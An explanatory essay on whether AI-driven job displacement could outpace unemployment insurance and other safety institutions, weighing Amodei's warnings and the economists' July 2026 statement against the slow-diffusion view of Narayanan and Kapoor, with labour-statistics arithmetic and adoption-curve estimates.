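# AI-driven job displacement and the speed at which social safety institutions can adapt

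## Safety institutions and what it means to outrun them

Workers are displaced when they lose their jobs because their employer no longer wants the work from them, whatever happens to total employment. In AI-driven displacement, the employer uses artificial intelligence to do that work instead. A translator whose agency switches to machine translation is displaced even if the agency hires a salesperson the same week. Safety institutions are the public bodies and programmes that replace lost income or help people back to work, such as unemployment insurance, job centres, retraining schemes and emergency cash payments. Governments designed most of them for recessions and the ordinary turnover of firms. Economists and policymakers disagree about whether AI could displace workers faster than these institutions can notice, respond and pay.

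The speed of displacement depends on both a technology's invention and its diffusion, or spread through firms and tasks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect milder effects and more time for workers and policymakers to adapt if AI systems stay narrow, improve gradually and spread slowly. They also expect evidence of the effects to emerge bit by bit, which makes it hard to know when to respond.

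### What the institutions do

Safety institutions are best known for replacing lost income. Social insurance, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* explains, collects contributions from a large majority of the workforce into a fund, which then pays qualifying members part of their lost income. The money covers rent and food while they look for work, so a bookkeeper with three months of benefits can hold out for a job that uses her skills instead of having to take the first one available. Using US data on automation, Brollo (2024) found in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that unemployment insurance let displaced workers find better job matches.

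Other programmes try to keep people in work or help them return to it. Employment offices share vacancies and require claimants to look for work, and some governments subsidise wages so that firms cut hours instead of staff. Retraining is for people whose occupation is shrinking, but the studies that Bengio and colleagues review show mixed results.

Benefits also support spending in a slump. When layoffs rise, total payments rise too, and because recipients spend most of the money quickly, shops and landlords lose less income and lay off fewer people. Economists call this an automatic stabiliser. It works best against a temporary shortage of demand. A displaced claims adjuster in a growing economy has a different problem, because customers are spending freely but nobody is hiring claims adjusters. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* centres on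 this distinction, arguing that the US insurance system was built for individual workers and cyclical shocks, not for a restructuring of the labour market.

### Unemployment insurance in the United States and elsewhere

Unemployment insurance (UI) makes time-limited payments to people who have lost covered jobs through no fault of their own. The American version dates from the 1930s. Each state runs its own programme within a framework set by federal law, and decides how much to pay and for how long. Employers finance almost all of the benefits through a payroll tax that goes into the state's trust fund, from which the state pays claims. Firms whose former workers claim more often generally pay a higher rate. If the trust fund runs out of money, the state can borrow from the federal government.

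A laid-off worker files a claim for unemployment insurance with the state. The state checks why she lost her job and how much she earned, generally over 12 months, and she must keep showing that she is looking for work. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. According to Equitable Growth, the maximum is 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina and 30 in Massachusetts. Freelancers and gig workers usually fall outside the program because no employer pays the tax for them, and many recent graduates lack the required earnings record.

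The recipiency rate is the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance. It is easy to misread because the unemployed include many people the insurance was never meant to cover. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, counted 7.1 million unemployed people in October 2026. Only 3.2 million of them had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The others had quit, or were entering or re-entering the labour market. So the recipiency rate would be far below 100 percent even if every state paid every eligible worker on time, and the system's present weaknesses lower it further.

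During downturns, 26 weeks of unemployment benefits is often too short. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has offered 13 to 20 more weeks in states with high unemployment. It relies on an automatic trigger, a rule that expands aid without a new vote when an indicator crosses a set level. The programme has played a very small part in recessions, which Equitable Growth blames on badly designed triggers. Congress has instead voted for temporary expansions nine times.

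In Germany, a single national agency pays unemployment insurance benefits, places people in jobs and funds their training. Employers and employees share the contributions. The benefit replaces about 60 percent of previous net pay (67 percent for parents). It typically lasts up to a year, or up to two years for older workers, and is followed by a means-tested benefit. Under *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, the agency also makes up part of the pay that employees lose when their firm cuts hours, so the firm can keep them on when orders fall. In much of the world, most workers have no unemployment insurance, and fewer than one in five unemployed people worldwide receive a cash unemployment benefit. Where most jobs are informal, with no contract or payroll contributions, displaced workers rely on savings, family or worse-paid informal work. Displacement there may lower earnings but hardly raise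 unemployment.

### Recognition, decision and delivery lags

Aid arrives late for reasons that are worth keeping apart, since each calls for a different remedy.

The recognition lag is the time it takes to notice a shock. The fullest official count of displaced Americans comes from a survey that the government conducts every second January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers job losses from January 2023 to December 2025 and came out on 27 August 2026. A worker who lost a job in January 2024 had just missed the previous survey period, and so first appeared in the published count 31 months later. The Bureau's monthly layoff figures are faster, with October's published on 1 December, but they do not track what happens to the workers. Monthly data can also go missing. During the federal shutdown of October 2025, the government never collected that month's household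 survey, which left a permanent gap in the series. Employers do not reliably give warning either, and only about 45 percent of displaced workers with at least three years in the job had received written notice in advance.

The decision lag is the time between noticing a problem and deciding how to respond. The US jobs report of 4 January 2008 showed unemployment rising from 4.7 to 5.0 percent in one month, a strong hint of recession. The law extending unemployment benefits took effect on 30 June, almost six months later.

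The delivery lag is the time between the decision to provide aid and people receiving it. In the same downturn, President George W. Bush signed a law on 13 February 2008 that sent tax rebates to most households. The first payments went out at the end of April, nearly eleven weeks later.

An ordinary claim for unemployment insurance faces only the delivery lag, because the entitlement is already law. Nobody in government has to notice a trend or hold a vote before a laid-off welder can apply. The recognition and decision lags return when a shock requires something the existing programme does not offer, such as longer benefits, coverage for freelancers or a large number of new training places. An automatic trigger removes the need for a vote, but it still takes effect only after its indicator registers the shock.

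### What it means to outrun an institution

The displacement flow is the number of workers displaced per year, often given as a share of the workforce. Adjustment capacity is the number of displaced workers who can move into new jobs per year by any route, including ordinary hiring. AI outruns the safety institutions when workers are displaced faster than the institutions can pay them, or when the displacement flow exceeds adjustment capacity, so that a backlog grows.

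Paying and placing can fail separately. Suppose a state office can settle 10,000 claims a week and 15,000 arrive. After ten weeks 50,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant stands five weeks from a decision. More staff or simpler rules could clear that queue fairly soon. The backlog of people without jobs moves more slowly. Suppose that 4 million workers a year lose their jobs and adjustment capacity is 3 million. The backlog grows by a million a year, though every office may be doing exactly what its designers intended. If the flow then drops to 2.5 million, the spare capacity is half a million a year, and each year of overload takes two years to work off. (The arithmetic assumes that a long wait does not damage a worker's prospects. A queueing model can relax that assumption.)

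A state can therefore pay everyone promptly and still fall short, because benefits can run out before people find work. This happens to some people even when unemployment is low. In October 2026, when the unemployment rate was 4.1 percent, 2.0 million people had been jobless for 27 weeks or more, which is longer than most states pay benefits. They made up 27.6 percent of the unemployed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses a related idea in a policy paper that discusses disruption "beyond the economy's ability to adapt" and supports government measures to manage the pace of displacement if that point comes. The paper also covers a harder case, in which AI can substitute for human labour across most of the economy and no realistic mix of retraining and job matching restores full employment. Adjustment capacity itself would then be collapsing, and extra time would help much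 less than it does when jobs exist and people need a while to reach them.

### Flows, stocks and a sense of scale

Layoffs are a flow, counted per month, while unemployment is a stock, the number of people unemployed at a given moment. Unemployment can stay level even when layoffs are high, as long as people leave it as fast as they enter it.

Gross displacement differs from net job loss in much the same way. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Another 3.3 million quit. Employers hired 5.4 million people that month, and total payroll employment rose by 165,000. Employment can therefore grow in a month when more than a million and a half people lose their jobs, and they are the people who need the safety institutions.

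The current 1.6 million layoffs a month, about 1 percent of all jobs, are the baseline for judging any forecast of AI displacement. The market is calm, and Irwin (2026) notes in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the layoff rate is near historic lows. Even so, layoffs far outnumber displacements. The survey conducted every two years found 7.4 million displaced workers over three years, or about 2.5 million a year, while layoffs at the October pace would total about 19 million a year. The monthly count includes people dismissed for poor work and counts people more than once if they lose several jobs in a year. The survey asks adults aged 20 and over whether they lost a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position, and people may forget short jobs from two years back. None of those answers separates AI from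 other causes.

The US labour force was 170.7 million in October 2026, so one percent of it is about 1.7 million people. Existing displacement, at 2.5 million people a year, is about 1.4 percent of the labour force. The table shows the load that extra displacement would add if it were spread evenly over twelve months.

| Extra displacement in one year | People | Per month | Addition to ordinary monthly layoffs |
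|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the labour force | 1.7 million | 140,000 | 9 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.5 million | 710,000 | 44 percent |
| 10 percent | 17 million | 1.4 million | 89 percent |

An extra 1 percent over a year would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in layoffs, but if the same 1.7 million people lost their jobs in a single month, layoffs would double.

### Why displacement may not raise the unemployment rate

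To count as unemployed in the US survey, a person must have no job, be available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. People awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked. The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the labour force participation rate is its share of the adult population. Someone who loses a job and does not look for another is therefore outside the labour force and not counted in the unemployment rate.

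Whether displaced workers keep looking for work has a large effect on the unemployment rate. In October, 7.07 million people were unemployed, a rate of 4.14 percent. If 1.7 million more people lost their jobs and all of them searched for work, the rate would rise to 5.1 percent, enough to make the news. If all of them gave up, it would rise only to 4.18 percent, a change well within the survey's margin of error, while participation would fall from 61.9 to 61.3 percent. In practice, some would search and some would not. Labour-force exit, a displaced worker's lasting withdrawal from both work and job search, reduces the number of job seekers without anyone being hired.

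Of the 7.4 million workers displaced in 2023–25, 67.6 percent had jobs again in January 2026, 19.3 percent were unemployed and 13.1 percent, just under a million people, were outside the labour force. Some of that last group will return, but a single interview cannot show who has left for good.

Falling participation alone, however, is poor evidence of displacement, as the data for late 2026 show. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November although payrolls shrank by 6,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour market, which lost about 178,000 people in the month and a million over the year. Between September 2025 and September 2026, participation likewise fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent while unemployment eased from 4.4 to 4.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment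 Situation Summary Table A. Household data, seasonally adjusted*. Hidden displacement would produce exactly this pattern.

The apparent fall in the labour force is probably mostly an artefact. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, points out that the Bureau adopts new population estimates every January without revising the earlier months, so comparisons across January mix two baselines. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. The one-month fall of 178,000 is small for a survey in which a change in employment must reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. Participation also drops when people retire or return to college. To distinguish displaced workers' exit from these other causes, statisticians have to ask displaced workers what happened next, and the official survey that does so has a 31-month lag.

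## The case that AI will displace workers faster than institutions can respond

Some AI developers and economists expect AI to displace workers faster than social safety institutions can adapt, because AI improves within months while laws and public agencies take years to change. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

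### Amodei's warnings in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Amodei told reporters that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which carried the interview, reported that he and others expected employers to stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and then hand the remaining work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They expected most workers and lawmakers to notice only afterwards.

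The low and high ends of that forecast would be very different problems. In today's US labour force, 10 percent unemployment means about 17 million people and 20 percent about 34 million, compared with 7.1 million in October 2026. The number of unemployed people would rise by 2 million a year if the rate reached 10 percent over five years, but by 27 million if it reached 20 percent in a single year, which is more than all the layoffs in an ordinary year.

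In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs and explained his reasons at length. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

By May, Amodei sounded more hopeful. At a press briefing he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. If AI does 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people can spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Employers still need them as long as customers want the extra output. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in unusual ways.

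Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated this as a change of story. He suggested that either new evidence had persuaded Amodei or the alarming version had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. The May remarks look more like a change of emphasis than of view, because Amodei's January essay already contained the same argument, including the 90 percent figure. He described the situation there as a stage that ends once machines do almost everything, and said he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI leaving the labour market as healthy as earlier technologies had.

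In June he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He gave no percentage or date. Over 13 months his warning had shifted from how soon the losses would come to how long they would last.

Others in the industry have gone further. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that the number of white-collar workers would fall within two to five years even if AI stopped improving (Fortune, 2025). The investor Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would replace 80 percent of jobs by 2030. According to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, many economists dismiss such figures and would rather ask how painful the transition will be. These forecasters also have money at stake in AI, and critics accuse Amodei of advertising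 his product by exaggerating its power.

### The July 2026 statement

People outside the AI industry now share the concern. On 13 July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 200, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, the number was close to 2,000. Among the signatories, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) names Paul Krugman from the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and former officials such as Gina Raimondo. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026).

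The signatories say AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. They propose no programme, budget or deadline, and Axios attributes the broad support to that vagueness. Signatories did not have to agree that displacement will outpace institutions.

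Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic, came closer to that view in his own comment. He said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but that AI "may give us only a few years", so anyone who waits for certainty will be too late. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a signatory who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that 10 percent job displacement within a decade is likely. Spread evenly, that would raise the number of Americans displaced each year by about two thirds.

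John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the statement. He wrote that it asked policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that AI companies are already choosing a direction. In his view, their pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, amounts to a plan for displacing workers. Cochrane's objection to steering the technology is weaker against preparing the safety institutions, since a state can modernise its claims system without deciding which AI products should exist. It applies more to retraining schemes, because officials have to guess which jobs will last.

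### The argument in steps

Amodei's essays contain most of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems gain new abilities within months.
2. Software spreads without new factories, so employers can put those abilities to use quickly.
3. AI affects many occupations at once, so displaced workers have fewer places to go.
4. Laws and agencies change over years.
5. Many workers will therefore lose their jobs before the institutions have adapted.

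The second step depends on a difference between software and machinery. A manufacturer has to build a separate combine harvester for each farm that buys one, while an AI developer can offer a new model to every customer on the day of its release, although running it for all of them takes data centres. Amodei adds that businesses are adopting AI much faster than they adopted any earlier technology. Where established companies are slow, he expects start-ups to help them adopt it or to take their customers.

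The third step in the argument is AI's breadth, which sets it apart from most earlier automation. Amodei writes that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so if AI disrupted only one of these fields, people could move to the other two. If it disrupts all three, they have to look for much less similar work. He also expects AI to be good at many of the new jobs that growth would normally create. And because AI seems to be moving up from weaker to stronger performers within each field, it may hit people of lower intellectual ability in every field, a problem that retraining does little to solve. A backlog of displaced workers could therefore grow both because AI displaces people faster and because its breadth makes it harder for them to adjust.

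Amodei thinks displaced workers may be able to rely on physical work only for a short time, because AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that depend on human contact, but doubts there are enough of them. Economists point to comparative advantage, the principle that people can earn a living by specialising where they are least outmatched, even if AI is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit, and wages could be very low in any case.

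Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company statement with the same title as Amodei's essay, supports the fourth step by describing policymaking as "built for a slower world". The company wants better statistics on displacement and an unemployment insurance system that can expand much faster. It concedes that AI may make some of its proposals inadequate before anyone can carry them out. But "years" is too pessimistic for some kinds of help. In 2008 Congress extended unemployment benefits within six months of a clear warning. The step is more plausible for programs that do not exist yet, such as insurance for freelancers or a large new training system.

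The argument that disruption will outpace institutions is less common than its prominence suggests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, recorded between 2018 and 2026. They then sorted the arguments about jobs by mechanism. Of the 37 pessimistic arguments, five, each from a different guest, were that disruption would outpace institutions, and six were that a few people would capture the gains. Five optimistic arguments were that retraining and good policy can manage the transition. One host's guests are a poor sample of economists or the public, and many of them spoke before today's AI systems existed.

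Koçak and colleagues traced 47.8 percent of disagreements about jobs to forecasts and only 7.5 percent to present facts. People who agree about today's labour market can still disagree completely about its future, so evidence on the pace of AI is directly relevant to the dispute.

### How fast capabilities are improving

Amodei's favourite example is programming. In about two years, he wrote in January, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. (In June he gave four years for a similar change.)

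*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about double the scores of two other recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise took 13 months, less than half the 31-month lag in the official count of displaced workers.

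The test measures only finished projects, so a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs. A freelance illustrator also has to find clients, work out what they want and revise the drawings when they change their minds. A client who switches to AI needs somebody to pick out the good results, because most fall short. Even so, freelancers could lose a lot of income well before AI can do all of their work, and most of them have no unemployment insurance.

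In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the models improve as much during a six-month decision lag as they used to in a year. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, so better models may speed up progress again. But the estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions, and a lot of office work consists of finding out what the instructions should be. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so officials who rely on the published version cannot see it.

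### From capability to layoffs

None of this evidence measures job losses, and the weakest step in the argument is inferring whom employers will dismiss from what AI can do. Some of the best evidence against that inference comes from Anthropic, whose head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect a noticeable one within a year. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers whose jobs contain few. He also found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handled every task.

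The fastest version of Amodei's 2025 forecast has already failed, since unemployment stood at 4.1 percent seventeen months after he made it. The slowest version runs until May 2030, so the forecast could still come true. McCrory's analysis came four months before the 41.3 percent score, and his prediction covers only the year to July 2027.

Amodei uses the history of farming to explain the reassuring figures. As machines took over parts of the work, each farmer produced more, and the number of farmers may even have grown. Employment fell steeply only when machines could do nearly all of the work. If office work follows the same course, employment could look healthy until shortly before it drops. The gaps that McCrory found would then be keeping people employed, and Amodei expects them to close. Developers collect the tasks on which a model fails and train the next one on them, often fixing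 a weakness within months. But a healthy labour market is equally consistent with Amodei's account and with the view that no drop is coming.

Hiring is a somewhat better test, because Amodei expected employers to stop recruiting before they started dismissing people. McCrory found that hiring of young workers had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. That matches the first stage of the forecast, though it could also be an ordinary adjustment in an otherwise sound labour market. Safety institutions would be slow to notice either way, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job, so she isn't counted in layoffs and often cannot claim unemployment insurance.

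Amodei accepts that many companies will take years to adopt AI, and says his forecast allows up to five years for this reason. Slow adoption, in his words, will "merely buy us time". That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that the jobs will ever go, but it does less to support the claim that institutions will be too slow, because they need time to respond. If employers adopt AI one after another over a decade, the same total job loss puts far less strain on benefit offices and retraining schemes than if most adopt it within two years. The growth in business adoption that Amodei cites does not show which will happen, since a company can use AI every day without dismissing anyone.

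## The case that slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Employers usually take time to replace workers after a machine becomes able to do their work. They first have to find a product that uses the new technology, fit it into their procedures, train staff and decide who is liable for its errors. Many economists therefore expect AI's effects on employment to lag behind its abilities by years or even decades, which would give governments time to prepare.

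Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential version of this argument in April 2025. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet (summarised in Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They expect it to change the economy profoundly, but "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts, *Lab vs. Life*).

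### From invention to layoffs

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, gives the example of legal work. Training a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Most of the recent advances in AI have been inventions.

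Suppose an insurer buys an AI agent that can assess car damage as well as its human adjusters. The agent needs access to claims records in a thirty-year-old database. The regulator wants a reason for every refusal, and the insurer's lawyers want to know who is liable for a wrong one. Managers run the agent alongside the adjusters for a year to compare their decisions, then redesign the department around the disputed claims that still need a person. The insurer needs fewer adjusters only after all of this, and it may reduce their number by not replacing those who leave.

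A more capable model would shorten few of these steps, because most of the obstacles lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this in a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They predict slow effects even if AI progress doesn't stall, and they told readers who came to agree with them after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 release that they might have misunderstood the prediction. They add that earlier software has already sped up much of the work AI is good at, so the remaining delays are often elsewhere. In law, competition can also absorb the gains, because if both sides in a lawsuit can draft motions twice as fast, they may file twice as many.

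### How long electricity and computers took

The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to replace the steam engine, which saved little. The engine had turned a long overhead shaft that drove every machine by belts, so the building was laid out around the shaft. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory in the order of the work, which often required a new building. One economist in the survey described below estimated that 50 years passed before the median manufacturer had switched to electricity.

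Households were also slow to adopt new technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares how long several technologies took to spread in the United States, and OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* gives a figure for the personal computer.

| Technology | Milestone | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | From no households to 70 percent | 60 years | Epoch AI |
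| Electricity | From no households to 70 percent | 40 years | Epoch AI |
| Personal computer | From the first mass-market model (1981) to a majority of homes | 20 years | OODA Loop |
| ChatGPT | From launch to weekly use by 30 percent of the population | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because households had to pay for wiring or a computer, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. But adoption was speeding up long before AI. On Epoch AI's fitted trend, the time a successful consumer technology needed to reach 70 percent of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, gives about 13 years. Anyone using history to predict a slow transition should probably start from 13 years rather than 40. Household adoption is also weak evidence of when firms will reorganise.

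### The reasons economists gave

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists to forecast AI's effects on the US economy and explain their answers. Most expected substantial progress in AI but predicted that growth and employment would stay fairly close to their existing trends. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread unevenly and late.

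Several people argued from history. One wrote that most general-purpose technologies since electrification had taken two to four decades to raise productivity after their invention, but expected AI to be faster because its users need less new equipment. The economist who mentioned the 50-year switch to electricity also expected AI to spread faster, but thought changing organisations and getting past regulation would still take time.

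The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds two more reasons. First, some tasks depend on human labour that AI does not speed up. If a hospital's doctors write their notes in half the time but it has no more surgeons or nurses, it can do few extra operations. Second, energy and chips are scarce, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. If computing stays expensive, employers will automate only the work where they save the most money.

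Some economists also mentioned the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily at first on retraining and new procedures, which national accounts mostly do not count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore low for some years and then rises. This makes weak productivity figures hard for governments to interpret, since they could mean either that firms are ignoring AI or that they are reorganising around it.

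These answers are better evidence about growth than about jobs. When the economists explained their forecasts of labour force participation, they most often cited AI replacing workers, people moving between occupations, and an ageing population. A few did apply the argument about delay to employment, including one who expected little change by 2030 because adoption would lag and displaced workers would look for other jobs. But a firm can cut staff well before its use of AI affects national output, so workers could be displaced quickly even if growth is slow.

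### New work after automation

Earlier automation also left plenty of work for people. When machines make something cheaper, customers often buy more of it, and the machines create new tasks. Personal computers emptied the typing pools, but firms then needed programmers, support technicians and eventually web designers.

Radiology is a common recent example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that the clinic has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. A single prestigious hospital may be growing for other reasons, but the case shows that an employer can use AI extensively and still need more of the workers AI was supposed to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist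 of directing and checking AI systems.

Amodei's objection, that AI may also be good at the new jobs, is hard to test in advance, and timing is a more immediate problem. Many respondents in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected AI to replace workers in the short term and new jobs to make up for the losses in the long term. One economist, imagining rapid progress, described labor force participation falling by 2030 because workers lose jobs faster than they can retrain, then recovering by 2050 as job markets adapt. In that scenario, a bookkeeper who loses her job at 50 in 2030 would be 70 by the time participation recovers. New tasks can sustain total employment over a generation without helping the workers displaced first, who are the ones who depend on the safety institutions.

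### Generative AI at work

At first glance, the adoption figures seem to count against the view that adoption is slow. Using nationally representative US surveys, Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that by late 2024, 27 percent of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Workers adopted it faster than the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Worldwide, Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent.

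Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how much people use AI and for what. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The published version of the study by Bick and colleagues puts the range higher, at 1 to 7 percent, with time savings of 1.4 percent of all work hours. That is about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, and few employers could cut a job because of a saving that small.

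People who adopt AI can also keep using it in limited ways for a long time. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Doctors have good reasons for caution, including malpractice suits, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

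The reply is convincing about 2024, but those figures are now two years old. Epoch AI, using data from the payment-card company Ramp, estimated in 2025 that nearly 40 percent of American businesses were paying for AI, and a simple extrapolation reached 80 percent by 2028, though Epoch warns that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they admit in their guide that this was wrong. Internet users in the 1990s had years to learn while prices fell and connections improved, whereas AI companies release new abilities to everyone at once. They still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

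### Whether agents remove the delay

AI agents are a more serious challenge to the argument. An electric motor was of limited use until the owner rearranged the factory, but an agent can in principle read the same emails, open the same programs and fill in the same forms as the employee it replaces. It can also write the software that connects it to an old database. If agents become good enough, an employer could replace workers before reorganising.

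In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *AI as Normal Technology* that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They were discussing Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The single prompt that Google said produced the system ran to thousands of lines, so someone still had to do a great deal of work to specify the job. Google released neither the code nor the logs.

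Poor reliability is another obstacle to adoption. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose, in a paper written with others, measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The difference affects how many clerks an employer needs. If an agent processes 95 percent of invoices correctly and flags the rest, one clerk can handle the flagged ones. If it makes just as many errors but nobody can tell where they are, the clerks have to check every invoice.

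According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over. Despite rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, agents are not yet assistants that people can rely on without checking, but they are much closer than when he set the test.

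In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan maintained their main conclusion that rapid, widespread job displacement of the kind Amodei predicted is unlikely. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that concession more important, although faster research would not by itself resolve questions of liability or regulation.

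### How much notice institutions would get

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and then slowly again. Suppose AI eventually displaces 17 million Americans, a tenth of the labour force, following the standard logistic version of this curve. If cumulative displacement takes *T* years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of that total, annual displacement peaks at about 1.1 × 17 million ÷ *T* workers, *T*/2 years after the 10 percent mark.

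If *T* is 20 years, governments have ten years to prepare between the 10 percent mark and the peak, which adds about 930,000 people a year to the 2.5 million whom employers already displace. If *T* is 5 years, they have two and a half years, and the peak adds 3.7 million a year. The official count of displaced workers can lag by 31 months, so in the fast case some early losses would not appear in it until around the peak.

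Slow diffusion also makes the early signs of displacement harder to detect. In the 20-year case, going from 1 to 10 percent of total displacement takes about 11 years and affects roughly 1.5 million people, or 140,000 a year. Officials would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary displacement, and politicians would have little reason to act on it.

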